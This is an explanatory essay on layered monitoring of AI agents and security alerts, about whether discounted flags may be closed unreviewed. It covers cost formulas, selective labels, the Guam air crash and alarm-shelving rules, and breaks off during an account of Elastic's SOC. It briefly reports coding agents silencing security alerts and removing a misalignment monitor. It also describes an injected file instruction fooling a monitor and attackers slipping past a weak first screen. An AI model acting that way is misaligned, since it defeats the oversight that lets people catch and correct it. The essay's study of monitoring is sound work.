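# Should an AI Monitoring System Ever Close an Alert That No One Has Reviewed?

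## How a flag moves through layered monitoring

Layered monitoring uses several monitors in sequence to supervise a system that produces more activity than people can read. The early monitors use little computing power and check everything, while the later ones are slower and more careful and check only what the earlier ones pass on. A person usually makes the last decision. A flag is an alarm that a monitor raises about one piece of activity. Computer security teams, who have long worked this way, call it an alert. The team that receives and investigates an organisation's alerts is its security operations centre, or SOC.

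AI developers now use the same kind of layered monitoring for AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out tasks in many steps. Agents make mistakes and sometimes attempt things that nobody authorised. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI research body, monitoring can prevent harm by detecting such behaviour and triggering automated safeguards or human review. But a later layer can also overrule an earlier one, leaving a discounted flag, which is an alarm that one monitor raised and another judged harmless or not worth attention. Organisations differ on what should happen to these flags.

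### Why the monitors come in layers

The most obvious reason to layer monitoring is volume. OpenAI monitors the coding agents its own staff use. In *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, Tarre (2026) reported tens of millions of sessions over five months, with about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts sent to people. At one minute per session, one person would need about 167,000 hours to read ten million sessions, or more than eighty working years.

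The obvious substitute for a human reader is another AI, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes having one frontier agent monitor another as typical. But a capable monitor is expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Google DeepMind screens requests to its Gemini models for help with cyber-attacks, estimates that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost. Even a smaller monitor adds to the cost. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic) puts the extra running cost at about 25% when Claude 3.5 Haiku acts as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

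Both teams cut the bill with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal numbers the monitored model has already computed while processing the text. The probe looks at everything, and the expensive model looks only at what the probe passes on. Cunningham and colleagues write the cost per harmless item as

total cost = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ is the cost of the first stage, C₂ the cost of the second, and f the fraction of harmless items that the first stage passes on. They leave harmful items out of the sum because these make up a negligible share of real traffic. With their illustrative figure of 0.1% overhead for a probe, and a second stage as costly as the monitored model itself, a probe that passes on 5% of harmless items brings the total to 5.1% of the model's own cost. In their tests the best first stages cut the cost more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance.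 Kramár and colleagues found that a probe backed by Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the running cost. For a system in production, *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that surveys current practice, cites Anthropic's own estimate of roughly 1% of compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

When the first layer is this cheap, most of the money goes to the layers behind it. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of two-tier screening of web requests for attacks, estimates that one fast first tier costs about $93,000 a year for a service with ten million requests a day. By its calculation, if the slow tier examines a share b of harmless traffic, it becomes the larger expense when one examination costs more than 1/b calls to the fast tier. For b = 5% that is 20 calls, or $0.0005. For b = 0.1% it is 1,000 calls, or three cents. Five minutes of anyone's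 paid time costs much more than three cents, so when people form the slow tier, their time is the larger expense even if they see only one harmless request in a thousand. That time is the review budget, measured as the hours reviewers can work or the number of flags they can handle in a given period.

Layers can also help a system catch more failures. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report by authors from companies, universities and civil-society groups, recommends controls before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single control catches every kind of failure. Layers that exist to save money, however, can only reduce what the system catches, because they work by filtering things out. Most real systems use layers for both purposes.

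### One flag, from the first monitor to the last decision

Suppose a company asks an agent to free disk space on a server, the agent deletes a folder of backups, and a probe scores the run. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. A run that scores at or below the lower one passes as harmless, a run that scores at or above the upper one immediately counts as an alarm, and a run that falls between them goes to the more expensive model. Cunningham and colleagues tested a simpler version with a single threshold, in which any run below it counts as harmless and no other monitor sees it. In this example, the backup run scores high enough to be flagged and sent on for further monitoring.

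The second layer is a language model that reads the whole transcript. The transcript includes an instruction to clear out anything older than a year, so the model classifies the deletion as part of the job and discounts the flag. If the model had upheld the flag, it might have gone through more automated stages. The headings of OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) list activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation before any human response. A person would then have read the run, possibly asked the user about it, and decided whether it was a real problem.

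Now suppose the instruction to clear out old files came from a text file the agent had opened, not from the user. In that case, the language model was wrong to discount the probe's flag. Whether anyone finds out depends on what the system does with discounted flags.

### What can happen to a discounted flag

The system can escalate the flag anyway, on the principle that one harmless verdict is not enough to close it. *HydroJEV* (2026) describes a system with such a rule, which screens water distribution networks for attacks and faults. A harmless verdict from the fast screen stands only if a second screen returns the same verdict, and a language model reviews every other case. A failed call to the fast screen never counts as harmless, so a technical failure cannot close an alert.

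Downgrading is milder, since it lowers the flag's priority but keeps it on a path to some reviewer. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 works, distinguishes this kind of ranking from filtering. A filter removes alerts before an analyst sees them, while a ranking orders them so that analysts spend their time on the most valuable ones first. Analysts may still never reach the alerts low in the queue. The survey's measure of this is the uninvestigated rate, the share of all alerts on which nobody has reached a decision.

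A system can also hold a flag without scheduling a review and reopen it if new evidence arrives. Some commercial SOC software offers a version of this called risk-based alerting. Each weak signal adds to a running risk score for a user or a machine, and analysts receive an alert only when the total crosses a threshold. The deleted backups might add little to the score on their own, but they would matter much more if the same agent switched off a log the next day. Vendors report large reductions in alert volume in their documentation, though Ndichu and colleagues found little peer-reviewed evaluation of the commercial products.

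The flag may instead go into an audit pool, from which the team reviews a random sample regardless of score. Most flags in the pool go unread, but because each had a known chance of being picked, the team can use the sample to estimate how many real problems the unread ones contain.

The remaining option is to close the flag without review. When the system closes a flag with a record, it keeps a note of what the flag was, which layer closed it and on what grounds. Silent suppression means the system closes or hides the flag without review and without telling anyone.

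People use "suppress" for several operations that differ in what a team can still do afterwards. Hiding a flag from a screen leaves it open, and anyone who removes the display filter will find it. Closing a flag without review takes it out of the queue, and it counts as dealt with in the statistics, but the record remains and someone can reopen it. Deleting the record is more serious, because a later investigator can't reopen the flag or draw it in a sample, and may never learn that the first monitor raised an alarm.

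Even a surviving record can mislead if it omits who made the decision. SOC filters commonly learn from analysts' past judgements, as Ndichu and colleagues describe. If software closed a flag and the record didn't show this, the flag would enter the next filter's training data as though a person had reviewed it and found nothing.

### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A miss is a real problem that the monitoring fails to bring to a reviewer, either because no layer flags it or because a later layer discounts the flag. A false alarm is a flag on something harmless. Four rates follow from these:

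- The catch rate is the share of real problems that a monitor flags. Many papers call it recall.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that a monitor flags.
- Precision is the share of flags that are real problems.
- The base rate is the share of items in a group that are real problems. The group may be all activity, or all flags, or only the discounted flags.

When real problems are rare, a monitor with a low false alarm rate can still have low precision, because even a small percentage of the many harmless cases outnumbers the few real ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about coding agents, and Ndichu and colleagues trace it in network security to work by Axelsson more than two decades old. They also cite a recent measurement in one large security operations center, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

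In an invented example, a company runs 1,000,000 agent tasks a day, and 100 of them are bad. Layer one flags 95 of the bad runs and 5% of the good ones, which makes 50,090 flags. Layer two reads those flags and passes 585 to people, including 85 that are real. It discounts the other 49,505, including 10 that are real. A reviewer needs five minutes for each flag.

| Group | Items per day | Real problems | Base rate | Hours to review all |
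|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 83,333 |
| Runs that layer one does not flag | 949,910 | 5 | about 1 in 190,000 | 79,159 |
| Flags from layer one | 50,090 | 95 | about 1 in 527 | 4,174 |
| Flags that layer two passes to people | 585 | 85 | about 1 in 7 | 49 |
| Flags that layer two discounts | 49,505 | 10 | about 1 in 4,950 | 4,125 |

Layer one's false alarm rate of 5% produces more than 500 false alarms for every real one. Layer two narrows the flags to a set that six people can review in an eight-hour day with a little overtime. Reviewing the flags it discounts as well would take more than 500 people. Reviewers find a real problem for every 34 minutes of work among the flags that layer two passes on, compared with about 412 hours among the discounted flags. The estimate for the discounted flags doesn't account for alert fatigue, the decline in people's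 response as alerts or false alarms multiply.

The same table also gives a reason to review discounted flags. The system misses 15 bad runs a day, and a monitor had already flagged 10 of them. A run whose flag was discounted is twice as likely to be bad as a run picked at random, and nearly forty times as likely as a run that layer one never flagged.

Layer two in this example discounts 10 of the 95 real flags it receives. That is about 10.5%, well above the usual tolerance for alert filters in production, which Ndichu and colleagues put below 2%. A filter at that limit would discount about two of them a day. The figure of ten keeps the arithmetic easy to follow and is not evidence of how real monitors perform.

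### When every layer can close a flag

A bad run reaches a person in this system only if layer one flags it and layer two passes the flag on. Layer one flags 95% of bad runs, and layer two passes on 85 of every 95 flagged, or 89.5%. Multiplying the two rates gives the share that reaches a person, 0.95 × 0.895 = 0.85. The same rule applies to any number of layers, provided that each layer's catch rate is measured on the problems that reach it. If five layers each pass on 95% of the real problems they receive, only 77% get through all five. Adding a layer that can close flags may save people a lot of work, but it can never increase the share of real problems that reach them.

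The first layer therefore limits what the whole system can catch. *WebOverlay* (2026) measured this in web crawling, using a lightweight detector in front of a better model to find overlays on 2,364 pages. Halving the traffic to the better model lost roughly a third of the true overlays at the first step, and no later step could recover them. The paper recommends running the better model on every page wherever a miss does lasting damage. In *Escalate or Close*, results varied widely with the choice of first layer. The paper's fast model, working alone, escalated 99% of the attacks in a family absent from its training data. When a lightweight screen forwarded only the top 20% of traffic to it, the figure fell to 79% with one screen and 19% with another. With a rule-based screen it was 97%, but the same arrangement escalated only 29% of a group of recent attacks that bypass a login, because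 the rules gave most of them a score of zero.

Multiplying catch rates from separate tests assumes that the layers err independently. Suppose layer one catches 95% of bad runs and layer two would catch 90% if it read every run. With independent errors, both layers flag 85.5% of bad runs. If layer two would also miss every run that layer one misses, both flag 90%. If the layers never miss the same run, the figure is 85%. So in a chain where each layer can close a flag, shared blind spots slightly raise the final catch rate.

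Shared blind spots are harmful when either monitor alone can send a run to a person, because a bad run then goes unseen only if both monitors miss it. If one monitor misses 5% of bad runs and the other misses 10%, independent errors leave 5% × 10% = 0.5% unseen. If their blind spots fully overlap, 5% go unseen and the weaker monitor adds nothing. A second look at discounted flags works the same way. It recovers only those of the ten lost problems that the second reader does not also wrongly discount.

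Layered monitoring reduces false alarms when the layers make independent errors. Layer two can clear 49,495 of layer one's false alarms because it does not repeat them. Cunningham and colleagues found in tests that a weak screen followed by a strong model sometimes did slightly better than the strong model alone. They attributed this to uncorrelated errors, with the screen removing many more would-be false alarms than real problems. They warn that the gain may vanish against an attacker, since anyone who can get the weak screen to rate a request as clearly harmless avoids the strong model entirely.

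### The question and four answers

When a later layer overrules an alarm, must the flag still reach some reviewer at a lower priority, or may the system close it unseen? Four answers are in use or under serious discussion:

1. The system never closes a flag unseen: a later layer may downgrade it, but some reviewer eventually looks at every one.
2. The system closes low-value flags automatically, because reviewers' time is worth more on the flags that remain.
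3. The system closes most discounted flags, and people review a random sample of them to measure what it is missing.
4. An AI reviewer takes the second look at every discounted flag and sends to people only those it finds worrying.

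## The case for never closing a flag unseen

Security teams usually start from something close to this guarantee. *REFINE* (2026), which describes an AI agent for alert triage, assumes that human analysts look at every alert by default, and tries to teach the agent which false alarms it can safely dismiss. The agent must catch every real threat and, within that limit, get as many verdicts right as possible. The paper sets this limit because an intrusion continues undetected if the agent dismisses a real threat, whereas a false alarm it fails to dismiss only stays in the human queue.

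### Mistakes that someone can still correct

The first stage of triage in a SOC either closes an alert or escalates it. A closed alert may receive no further review, as *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out, so a real attack that triage dismisses can continue undetected. A layer that can only lower a flag's priority may make the same mistake, but a reviewer can still correct it because the flag stays open.

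In the invented example from the previous section, 85 bad runs a day reach a person if the system closes the 10 real flags that layer two discounts. If it downgrades them, the number is

85 + 10 × q

where q is the share of downgraded flags that someone reviews while the answer still matters. The guarantee amounts to a promise that q equals 1, which brings the total to 95. At q = 0, downgrading catches no more than closing does.

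Some harms happen too fast for a low-priority queue. A reviewer who learns on Thursday that an agent deleted the backups on Monday can still make new ones before anyone needs them. If the agent had published customer records on Monday, a review on Thursday could do little except stop it from happening again. Downgrading a flag protects best against harms that are slow, reversible or likely to recur.

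### Closed flags produce no labels

A team that wants to hold a monitor to a 100% catch rate must be able to count the monitor's misses. To do that, it needs labels, which are verdicts on whether each flag was a real problem. Reviewers provide these labels, but they can only label flags they see.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In bail decisions, one of their examples, researchers learn whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge released that defendant, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists instances of the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation, among other fields.

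In layered monitoring, the team learns whether a flag was real only if someone reviews it, just as a court learns how a defendant behaves on bail only if the defendant is released. Reviewers in the invented example see 585 flags a day and find 85 real problems, so the team knows that layer two's precision is about 15%, but not its catch rate. If none of the 49,505 flags closed without review was real, layer two caught every real problem that reached it. If all of them were real, it caught 0.17%. Nobody would believe the second figure, but the labels alone can't rule it out.

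The missing labels also make some improvements easier to test than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working for a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. Repayment records showed whether the software was right when it would have refused a loan that a human officer had approved. But when it would have approved a loan that the officer had refused, there was no repayment record to check.

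D’Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that gives the size of this gap. Suppose that lending to someone who defaults costs 1, and that refusing someone who would have repaid costs ℓ. Let L and U be the lowest and highest possible values for the difference in average error cost between the software and the officers. With one set of officers and no further assumptions,

U − L = (1 + ℓ) × P(officer refuses and software would approve)

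More data of the same kind will not narrow this range, because it depends on cases whose outcome nobody observes.

For alert filters, this means that a team can test a stricter filter on its old records but not a looser one. People have already reviewed the flags that a stricter filter would newly close, so the team can count how many real problems it would lose. A looser filter would send reviewers flags that the old one closed unseen. Reviewing 1,000 of these might waste 83 hours or catch 1,000 more real problems, and the team can't tell which from its old records. A team that relies on those records will therefore only find evidence for closing more flags.

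Statistical methods can correct for missing labels, but they need assumptions that automatic closing tends to break. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact values for the measures it studies under two conditions. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded features, whether a case has a label is unrelated to the true answer. The second, called overlap, is that every kind of case has some real chance of getting a label. A filter that closes every flag below a fixed score may well meet the first condition, since its decision depends only on recorded data, but it fails the second because flags below that score have no chance of review.

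In SOCs, labels are scarce even for alerts that analysts do see. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), which compares methods of alert triage, cites a survey by Jalalvand and colleagues that identifies sparse labels and slow feedback from analysts as central challenges. Closing flags unseen worsens the shortage among the flags the team knows least about. But reviewing a random sample of closed flags would also restore overlap, with far less work than full review, so the need for labels alone supports reviewing some discounted flags rather than all of them.

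### Who answers for a closure

Under the guarantee, a named person closes each flag, so if a closure is a mistake, the organisation can ask that person why and change the instructions. When a filter closes 49,505 flags in a day, the only human decision behind them may be a threshold that someone set a year earlier. Analysts also write filter rules under pressure. Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression rules among the ways analysts cope with a steady stream of poor alerts, and warn that sophisticated attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots.

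The crash of Korean Air flight 801 shows what can happen when nobody sees a warning. On 6 August 1997 the Boeing 747 hit high ground about three miles southwest of Guam's airport while approaching to land at night, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and part of its report, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain* (2000), analyzes an alarm that did not sound.

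The alarm was part of a ground-based system called the minimum safe altitude warning. It alerts air traffic controllers, by sight and sound, when an aircraft descends or is about to descend below a safe height, and the controllers then warn the crew. At Guam, the system had covered a radius of 55 nautical miles around the radar. Because controllers believed many of its alerts were false, staff of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, prepared new settings in 1993 that blocked every alert within 54 miles. That left a ring one mile wide, less than 4% of the original area. The settings took effect in February 1995.

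The FAA meant this as a temporary fix. According to NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), staff at Guam, the regional office and the FAA's technical centre reportedly agreed to use it until they found a better solution, but no document records the agreement. FAA inspectors noticed the blocked alerts in July 1995 but listed them as an "informational" item, which required no follow-up. New software in April 1996 kept the same settings, and the report of the next inspection, in April 1997, didn't mention them.

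After the crash, investigators simulated the flight with the original settings and found that controllers would have received a warning 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that this was enough time for the approach controller to call the tower, the tower to call the crew, and the crew to avoid the hill.

The board, however, treated the blocked alarm only as a contributing factor, citing the FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the warning system and its failure to manage the system adequately. It found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly, and the first officer and flight engineer's failure to monitor and cross-check the captain. The captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training contributed to those failures. It is also unclear how much another warning would have helped. The board's findings, reproduced in the FAA's *KAL801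 Findings* (2022), include the captain's failure to react to a warning from the aircraft's own ground-proximity system and to the first officer's call to abandon the landing.

The Guam case also differs from a discounted flag. The settings there stopped alerts from arising at all, so there was nothing to downgrade, and a warning 64 seconds before the crash would have been useless in a low-priority queue. The accident is better evidence about accountability, because the temporary fix had no written reason, no expiry date and nobody responsible for ending it, and it lasted until the crash two and a half years later.

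The FAA had lost track of its warnings at sites other than Guam. According to the NTSB chronology, the agency later rechecked all 193 sites with the system and found one, Fayetteville, North Carolina, where nobody had adapted the settings to a new radar. Test flights at 23 sites then revealed an area around Florence, South Carolina, where the system was blocking alerts without anyone's knowledge.

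### Rules that come close to the guarantee

The nearest rule in aviation, the US regulation 14 CFR 25.1322, covers alerts in the cockpits of large aircraft rather than alerts on the ground. It took its current form in November 2010, according to the FAA. The text printed by the FAA (2022) requires designers to provide a way to suppress the attention-getting part of an alert, such as a sound, when a fault in the alerting function sets it off and it interferes with flying the aircraft safely. The control must not be so easy to reach that the crew could operate it by accident or out of habit. When an alert is suppressed, the crew must see a "clear and unmistakable annunciation" that it has been.

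This guarantees that a crew knows when it is flying without an alert, but the crew still may not see every alert the aircraft could produce. The same paragraph requires designers to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts from appearing, and it does not require an announcement when an alert is prevented.

In chemical plants, refineries and water networks, operators can "shelve" a nuisance alarm, hiding it for a while until someone deals with the underlying problem. *Alarm Shelving Relieve the Symptoms of Nuisance Alarms*, a guide from the safety consultancy exida, describes shelving as a function that control systems must have under two alarm management standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682.

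Vendors' manuals show how this works. In Rockwell Automation's *Shelve alarms*, an operator needs specific permissions to shelve an alarm and must set a duration, after which the alarm returns automatically. Until then, it disappears from the main banner but stays in the summary list. *Alarm shelving and suppression*, the manual for another control system, WinCC OA, describes a log that records which user shelved an alarm and a dashboard that counts the alarms currently shelved. Rubicon Water's *Shelving and Unshelving Alarms in the Alarm List* describes a maximum period that runs from when an operator first shelves an alarm. Operators can extend a shelving within that period, but they can't keep the alarm out of sight indefinitely by renewing it.

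Shelving ensures that a silenced alarm comes back and that colleagues can find it in the meantime, but nobody has to examine it while it is shelved. Shelving also suits industrial equipment better than AI agents. A tank that is too full on Monday will probably still be too full when the timer runs out, so the alarm will sound again. A flag on an agent's run concerns something that has already happened, so when the timer runs out, the system needs to send the flag to a particular person.

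The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, comes closer to requiring human review. Anyone can send a platform a notice about content they believe is illegal, so a notice is equivalent to a flag. Article 16 allows a platform to decide on notices by automated means as long as it tells the sender it did so. Article 20 then gives the sender at least six months to complain free of charge, even if the platform left the content up. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

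So software may close the flag once, and people must get involved only if somebody objects. The act also limits this right. Article 23 requires platforms, after a warning, to stop processing notices and complaints for a reasonable period from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. Micro and small enterprises are generally exempt from the complaints rule.

A right of complaint is hard to transfer to AI monitoring because there is often nobody to complain. When a language model dismisses a probe's flag, the user whose backups are gone may not know about the flag. An organisation that wanted similar protection would have to appoint someone to object on the user's behalf, or else review flags without waiting for an objection.

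All of these rules let people or software silence an alarm. The aviation rule and the shelving functions show when an alarm has been silenced, and the Digital Services Act puts people in charge when someone contests a decision. A guarantee that a person will review every alert would go further than any of these rules.

### How to downgrade a flag

The rules and the Guam accident together suggest what a careful downgrade involves. When the language model discounts the flag on the deleted backups because of the instruction to clear out old files, the system would keep the flag open and go through these steps:

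1. **Keep the original score.** The system stores the probe's score beside the language model's verdict. A reviewer can then see how strongly the two disagreed, and the team can later work out what a different threshold would have done.
2. **Record who or what discounted the flag, and why.** The entry names the model and its version, or the person, and gives the evidence behind the verdict. Here it should include where the instruction came from. A reviewer who reads that it came from a text file the agent had opened, and not from the user, can spot the mistake in seconds.
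3. **Assign an owner and a deadline.** The owner is a named person or team. The deadline depends on how quickly the harm could grow, and any extension counts from the original date, as in Rubicon Water's system. If the deadline passes without a review, the flag becomes overdue and moves up the queue. It does not close.
4. **Reopen the flag on new evidence.** The evidence may concern the same agent, as in risk-based alerting, or it may concern the monitor. Once the team learns that the language model has been trusting instructions from text files, it can search the recorded reasons and recall every flag that the model discounted on those grounds.
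5. **Let only a reviewer close it.** The reviewer's name and verdict go into the record, which gives the team a genuine label for testing the monitors.

The monitored agent must have no power over any of these steps, so it must not be able to lower a score, write the reason, extend a deadline or change the settings that decide which flags people see. *OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's coding agents weakened the company's misalignment monitoring in two internal incidents.

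### The objection from capacity

Leaving a flag open protects nobody if no one has time to read it. *CORTEX* (2025), which describes a team of AI agents for alert triage, cites the data breach at the American retailer Target, where a vendor's product raised alerts that went unnoticed among the many others. The Guam investigation provides two more examples. A separate radar display showed a warning about flight 801 six seconds before impact, but the controller responsible did not notice it. Inspectors had also documented the blocked alerts in a report by July 1995.

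Suppose the company in the invented example hires ten people to do nothing but read discounted flags. At five minutes per flag, they read 960 a day between them, about 2% of the 49,505 that arrive. If they pick flags at random, they find one extra real problem roughly every five days. If they start with the oldest, a flag that arrives at the end of the first month will wait more than four years to be read.

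Organisations with more flags than their staff can review tend to shrink the queue to fit the staff, as U.S. Bank did when it capped its alerts and Meta did when it closed user reports automatically. Even a legal right to human review can offer little protection. In October 2025 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that users appealing decisions on Facebook and Instagram did not appear to be able to explain why they disagreed or attach evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta disputes the finding. If the Commission is right, a person could supervise every appeal and still lack the information needed to overturn a bad decision.

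One reply is that an unread open flag is still more useful than a closed one. It takes little storage, and new evidence can bring it to a reviewer's attention without anyone having read the rest of the queue. Open flags also make the shortage of reviewers measurable. A manager who sees 48,000 more overdue flags every day knows that the monitors produce far more than the staff can read, and has to hire people, improve the monitors or accept the risk openly. If the software closes those flags, the queue looks empty and the shortage is hidden.

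A large backlog can also be a reason to repair the monitor that causes it. The FAA restored the warning system at Guam within 17 days of the crash, after adjusting its settings to produce fewer false alerts. Controllers then got about 18 nuisance alarms a day, and work to reduce them continued. The agency could have made the same adjustment before the crash, but once the alarms were silent, the staff at Guam had little reason to ask for it.

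Neither point makes it possible to read 49,505 flags a day. An organisation that relies on human reviewers at that volume can keep the guarantee only by narrowing it, for example to flags on irreversible actions. If those make up 2% of the discounted flags, reviewing about 990 a day would take 82 or 83 hours, a full day's work for ten or eleven people. The system would keep the record of the other 98% and the power to reopen them, but would not guarantee that anyone reviews them.

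The narrower guarantee works only if the sorting does not depend on the layer whose mistakes it is meant to catch. A language model that mistakes deleting the backups for routine tidying will probably also rate it as low in severity. A fixed list of actions avoids this problem. If deleting backups is on the list, the flag goes to a person however the model interpreted the instruction.

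## The case for closing low-value flags automatically

A team that guarantees human review only for flags on irreversible actions has already accepted that most other flags may go unread. Supporters of automatic closing think the system should close those flags. Somebody still has to sort and account for flags left open in the queue, and they take attention away from flags that are much more likely to be real.

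In the invented example, one in 4,950 discounted flags is real, compared with one in seven of the flags that layer two passes to people. A reviewer who spends five minutes on a passed flag is about 720 times as likely to be looking at a real problem. Opening a discounted flag while passed flags remain unread therefore almost certainly makes the company less safe, unless the discounted flag concerns a far greater harm. The argument is weaker once reviewers have read all the passed flags, which takes 49 hours of work a day. After that, reading discounted flags still costs wages, but it no longer takes time from likelier problems.

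Some organisations explicitly limit the time staff spend on operational work. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Search and Gmail running, take turns being on call for failures. According to O'Reilly's *Being On-Call*, a chapter of Google's book on the subject, the company caps purely operational work at 50% of their time and reserves the rest for engineering projects. Under such a cap, time spent on needless alerts leaves less for other operational work.

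### Alerts that call for no action

In chemical plants and refineries, an alert that requires nothing from the operator counts as a design fault. exida's *Alarm Management* explains that, under the ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 standards, an alarm must be something the operator can see or hear, indicate a problem rather than a normal condition, and require a timely response. A 2022 technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, also titled *Alarm Management*, classes alarms that require no action as nuisance alarms, along with those that normal operations trigger and those that repeat rapidly.

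In Control Global's *A step-by-step approach to managing alarms*, a specialist named Sands recalls alarms at the chemical company DuPont that went off whenever a pump turned on or off. Sands advises removing the alarms that operators don't need so that they can see the ones they need.

Plants do this through a procedure called rationalization. According to the International Society of Automation (ISA), a team compares each existing or proposed alarm with written criteria. If the alarm qualifies, the team documents its cause, its consequence and the action the operator should take, and then gives it a priority.

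Google applies a similar standard to pages, the messages that interrupt an on-call engineer. Its *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends that any rule that alerts a person should be simple to understand and represent a clear failure. *25% on-call rule, paging, actionable alerts* (2019), a set of notes on Google's book, repeats the book's advice that every page should be actionable. The book warns that frequent low-priority alerts tire engineers, who may then give serious alerts less attention than they need. It also warns that when an alert fires for the fourth time in a week and the first three had a harmless external cause, the engineer is tempted to assume that the fourth does too.

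These practices support automatic closing only up to a point. Rationalization removes a type of alarm after people have examined it and agreed that it never needs a response. A flag on deleted backups does need a response if it is real, and it is uncertain whether this particular one is. The doctrine also concerns what may interrupt people, and it allows the underlying signal to be kept. exida notes that a plant can set a limit that only logs data, without making it an alarm. So a company could use this reasoning to retire a monitoring rule that has never led to any action, but it would need a further argument to let software judge individual flags from a rule that sometimes leads to action.

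### When a review is worth its cost

That further argument compares the cost of a review with the harm it can be expected to prevent. Let p be the chance that a flag is real, r the chance that the reviewer recognises a real problem, L the harm that a successful review averts, and c the cost of the review. If the system closes the flag, the expected loss is p × L. If someone reviews it, the company pays c and still suffers the harm from any real problem that the reviewer fails to recognise. Review is the cheaper choice when

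c + p × (1 − r) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p × r × L > c

*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, published by C. K. Chow in 1970, gives a related rule for machines that classify patterns, such as printed characters, and can withhold an answer and pass the item on for separate handling. If a correct answer costs nothing, the machine should withhold its answer whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of withholding divided by the cost of an error. For a flag that software is about to close, the chance of being wrong is p, so the condition is p > c / L. The formula above adds r because the person who takes over can also be wrong.

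Suppose reviewers in the invented example recognise 80% of the real problems they see, and five minutes of their time costs $5. The last column below shows how much harm each problem would have to cause for reviewing the whole group to pay for itself.

| Group | Cost of reviewing all, per day | Real problems recognised | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that layer two passes to people | $2,925 | 68 | about $43 |
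| Flags that layer two discounts | $247,525 | 8 | about $31,000 |
| Runs that layer one does not flag | $4,749,550 | 4 | about $1.2 million |

Closing spam flags without review makes sense under the formula. If an unwanted message does $1 of harm, a $5 review loses money even when the message is certain to be spam, so software should make the decision alone. For an agent that could destroy $500,000 worth of customer data, a $5 review of a discounted flag prevents an expected $81 of harm. If the harm exceeds $1.2 million, the formula justifies reading even every run that no monitor flagged, which would take about 79,000 hours a day. A company in that position would do better to improve its monitors or stop agents from taking the action without permission.

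If reading discounted flags means leaving better ones unread, c has to include the harm that reviewers would have prevented by reading those, as well as the reviewers' wages. Fatigue adds to that harm. Suppose the same people read both groups, and the extra false alarms reduce r from 0.8 to 0.7 for the flags that layer two passes on. Reviewers would then miss 8.5 more real problems a day in that group, which is more than the eight they could catch by reading every discounted flag. Experiments on fatigue would have to measure the size of any such drop, and a separate team for the discounted flags would avoid it.

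### Errors in the estimates

The formula depends on p and L, which are hard for a company to estimate if it closes flags without reviewing them. Suppose a successful review averts $10,000 of harm. Review then pays if at least one flag in 1,600 is real, and the company closes the discounted flags because it believes the rate among them is lower. If real problems are a little more than three times as common among those flags as the company thinks, closing them is a mistake. But nobody labels the closed flags, so the company has no routine way to notice the error.

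Even an accurate average can hide a group of flags worth reviewing. For example, five of the ten real problems might be among 500 flags on runs where the agent took instructions from a text file. One in 100 of those flags would be real, so reviewing each one would cost $5 and prevent an expected $80 of harm. The company could close nearly all the other discounted flags and still recover half of what it was losing, but only if it knew which 500 to review.

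Errors in L can be larger, because the worst cases are rare. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 real problems do $1,000 of damage each and the remaining one does $50 million. The average is about $51,000, which is high enough to justify reviewing every discounted flag. A team that has seen only ordinary cases would put L at $1,000 and close all of those flags. L also depends on timing, since a review after the damage is done prevents much less than the full harm.

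The formula is therefore most reliable for common, minor problems, where a team soon learns how often they occur and how much harm a missed one does. For rare and severe harms, the result depends almost entirely on the team's guesses at these numbers.

### How a SOC closes alerts without a person

The software company Elastic describes how its own security team does this in *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC*. Elastic sells the product that the team uses, and the account also serves as marketing. The team handles tens of thousands of alerts a month, and an alert can close at three points before any person sees it:

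1. Fixed database queries look for known harmless explanations. The engineers who write a detection rule tag it with the checks that may clear its alerts. For an alert linked to an internet address, the software runs up to 16 queries. One of these looks for a low-risk login from the same address in the past 24 hours, using a method that resists phishing. If any query finds a match, the software closes the alert and tags it with the reason. It opens no case and uses no AI.
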